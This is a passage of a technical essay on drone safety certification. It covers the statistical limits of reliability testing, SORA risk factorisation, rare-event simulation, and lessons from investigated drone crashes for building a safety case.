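Suppose two versions of the software each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If 1% of each version's failures come from a shared mistake, both fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Showing by experiment that the pair fails no more than once in 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours of testing, as long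 as it would for a single system. Redundancy may well make the software safer, but nobody can test it long enough to measure by how much.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a long record without failures should lead us to believe. Suppose we start with no idea of the failure rate and treat all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

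t / (t + s)

After 3,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 3,000 is only one half. For a good chance of a million hours without failure, we need either about a million hours of testing or strong reasons for confidence before the testing starts. In the second case, the tests add little to that confidence.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies mainly at the higher SAIL levels, where European rules require EASA to examine the design itself. The SAIL III limit of one loss of control per 1,000 hours is easy enough to test.

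### Ways round the limit

SORA avoids the problem by splitting the death rate into factors. An applicant tests only how often the drone loses control, and uses a model of the drone's size, its speed and the people below to estimate the chance that a falling drone kills somebody. A parachute adds another factor. If a drone loses control once in 1,000 hours and its parachute fails 1% of the time, it falls freely once in 100,000 hours. Testing the drone and the parachute separately takes far less testing than measuring how often both fail together.

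Multiplying the failure rates understates the risk when one cause can disable both layers. If power failures cause a tenth of the losses of control and also disable the parachute, the drone falls freely about once in 9,000 hours instead of once in 100,000. The parachute may also behave differently in a real emergency. In May 2019, a Swiss Post delivery drone crashed near a group of children in Zurich after the line to its parachute broke.

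Prior evidence can help, within limits. Suppose reviews and proofs have made an engineer 90% sure that the flight software contains no fault that could cause a crash, but nothing is known about how often such a fault would cause one. After 3,000 hours without such a crash, the chance of one in the next 3,000 hours is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% under complete ignorance. If the engineer was only 50% sure at the start, the chance is at most 17%. The test record is the same in all three cases, so a reviewer has to examine where the 90% came from.

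Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed this kind of reasoning in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021). They studied self-driving cars whose use is limited at first and expands as their safety record grows. Their theorems bound how much confidence safe operation at one stage justifies in the safety of the next. The argument supports moderate claims about the near future, which may be enough to decide whether to expand use further.

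The UK CAA already permits something similar for drones. An operator approved at SAIL II may fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without losing control, the CAA may approve the operator at SAIL III, which allows up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, if the operating conditions are otherwise exactly the same. The operator must show that the denser areas bring no new hazards. This may be difficult for wind, because places with ten times as many people usually have taller buildings and rougher air between them. DLA Piper (2025) reports that trade associations in the United States urged the FAA to give similar credit for proven safety records under existing waivers.

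Rare-event simulation attacks the number of runs instead. Suppose only a gust above 4.75 standard deviations is fatal, which has a probability of one in a million under a Gaussian. Ordinary simulation needs about 100 million gusts to estimate this to within 10%. With *importance sampling*, the computer draws gusts from a distribution centred on the dangerous strength, then multiplies each result by

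(probability density under the real wind) / (density under the artificial wind)

to correct for having drawn too many strong ones. Fewer than 600 gusts then give the same precision.

The correction needs the density of the real wind, which an engineer with unknown noise does not have. If the engineer assumes a Gaussian when extremes are as common as in the North Sea measurements, the result will be precise but for the wrong wind distribution. Another technique, *splitting*, restarts many copies of a simulated flight from its near misses. It doesn't need the density, but it still draws gusts from the simulator. Both methods can help find dangerous situations, but neither can supply information about extreme gusts that is missing from the data.

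### What brought real drones down

Accident investigations have found causes that a certificate based on noise samples does not cover. The table lists five investigations, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) and the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). Several of the accidents had more than one cause.

| Accident | Causes | Would a noise-based certificate have covered it? |
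|---|---|---|
| Two Amazon delivery drones cut their motors in mid-air at an Oregon test site, December 2024 (NTSB) | Sensor fault in rain, after a software change | No. The controller acted on a false state. |
| Two Amazon delivery drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, October 2025 (NTSB) | Obstacle probably missing from the route data | No. The unsafe region did not include the crane. |
| Drones left their planned paths at a light show in Orlando, and one injured a child, December 2024 (NTSB) | Human error in setting up the show | No. The planned paths were in the wrong place. |
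| A survey drone drifted into a house roof in Wallsend, England, December 2019 (AAIB) | Navigation error, then late action by the pilot | No. The automatic controller was no longer flying the drone. |
| Most of a 500-drone light show fell into Melbourne's harbour, July 2023 (ATSB) | Wind above the drones' limit | Only if the samples included such wind. |

In the Oregon crashes, rain caused false readings in the drones' laser distance sensors, and the software registered the drones as having landed. A recent update had made the sensors more vulnerable to this. The crashes violated the assumption that the controller receives the true position and velocity, and no number of wind samples would have revealed the problem. Flight tests in the rain at a test site did reveal it, which is a good argument for repeating flight tests after an update.

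The crane in Arizona is an example of an incorrectly specified property. Even if every probability in a certificate were correct, the drone would still fly into an obstacle that nobody had included in the specification. Amazon responded with a non-probabilistic remedy, adding visual inspections for temporary obstructions such as cranes.

The Melbourne accident is the most relevant to these methods because they address wind. A certificate calculated from wind within the drones' limit would not have applied that evening, and the right protection would have been a flight rule with a reliable wind measurement. The accident also shows how losses can cluster. If each of the 500 drones in a show has a 1% chance of failing, the average loss is five drones per show. This could mean losing five at every show, or losing all 500 at one show in a hundred. The second pattern is realistic because the same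 wind acts on every drone at once, and a bound for a single drone does not rule it out.

These accidents are a selection, not a random sample, so the table does not show what share of crashes wind causes.

### A certificate as part of a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In SORA, the safety case is called a *comprehensive safety portfolio* and covers up to 17 safety objectives in areas such as design, maintenance, training, human error and adverse operating conditions. A noise-based certificate fits best under adverse operating conditions.

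SORA's division of the airspace gives the certificate a more specific use. EASA distinguishes the *flight geography*, where the drone flies normally, from a surrounding *contingency volume*. A drone that strays into the contingency volume is in an abnormal situation but still under control, and the crew or the software must bring it back or land it safely.

The engineer can therefore treat everything outside the flight geography as the unsafe region. Suppose a certificate shows that the drone leaves it on at most 1% of 15-minute flights, and tests show that the contingency procedure then fails at most 1% of the time. Wind causes a loss of control on at most

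0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of flights, or 0.0004 times per flight hour. This is within the SAIL III limit of 0.001 and leaves 0.0006 for motors, sensors, software and people. If each bound holds with 99.9% confidence, both hold with at least 99.8%.

Establishing each 1% figure takes 688 successful complete runs, or 1,376 for both, whereas proving 0.0001 directly at 99.9% confidence would take about 69,000 flights. A bound of 0.99 is far too weak on its own, but it can be useful in combination with another.

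The saving depends on testing the contingency procedure from the positions, speeds and winds in which drones leave the flight geography. They leave mostly in strong wind, so tests in calm air would overstate how well the procedure works. If it fails 20% of the time in the wind that pushed the drone out, the rate becomes 0.008 per flight hour, eight times the limit.

A conformal tube around the planned path can help set the width of the flight geography. Other claims need different kinds of evidence, as the table shows.

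| Claim in the safety case | Suitable evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| In permitted wind, the drone leaves the flight geography on at most 1% of flights | Noise-based or run-level certificate | Gusts that persist, a wrong mass, a change in the wind |
| The contingency procedure then works at least 99% of the time | Tests that start outside the flight geography | Testing only in calm air |
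| The drone flies only in permitted wind | Forecasts, measurements and a monitor | Stronger wind at height than at the sensor |
| The map shows every obstacle | Surveys and checks before flight | A new crane |
| Motors, sensors and batteries rarely fail | Component tests and flight hours | Ageing, rain or a bad batch |
| The drone flies the certified software | Control of software versions | An unreviewed update |
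| A falling drone rarely kills anyone | Model of the people below | A crowd that the map does not show |

EASA grades each safety measure by its *integrity*, how much it reduces the risk, and its *assurance*, how certain that reduction is. The measure's overall grade is the lower of the two. In a PAC guarantee, the bound on the success probability resembles integrity and the overall confidence resembles assurance. But the 99.9% confidence covers only sampling error, while EASA's assurance depends on who has checked the evidence. At the low level the applicant's declaration is enough, and at the high level the authority, or a body it designates, must verify the claim. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% would therefore not change the grade of a certificate that nobody outside the company had examined.

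For a SAIL III drone, 3,000 failure-free hours test the wind, motors, sensors and software together, including causes of failure that nobody thought to list. A noise-based certificate cannot replace that testing, but it is faster to redo when something changes. Building and solving the drone benchmark took only minutes, so an engineer can check a new route or a redesigned controller on a computer before anyone flies it, and then use the test hours on the designs that pass.
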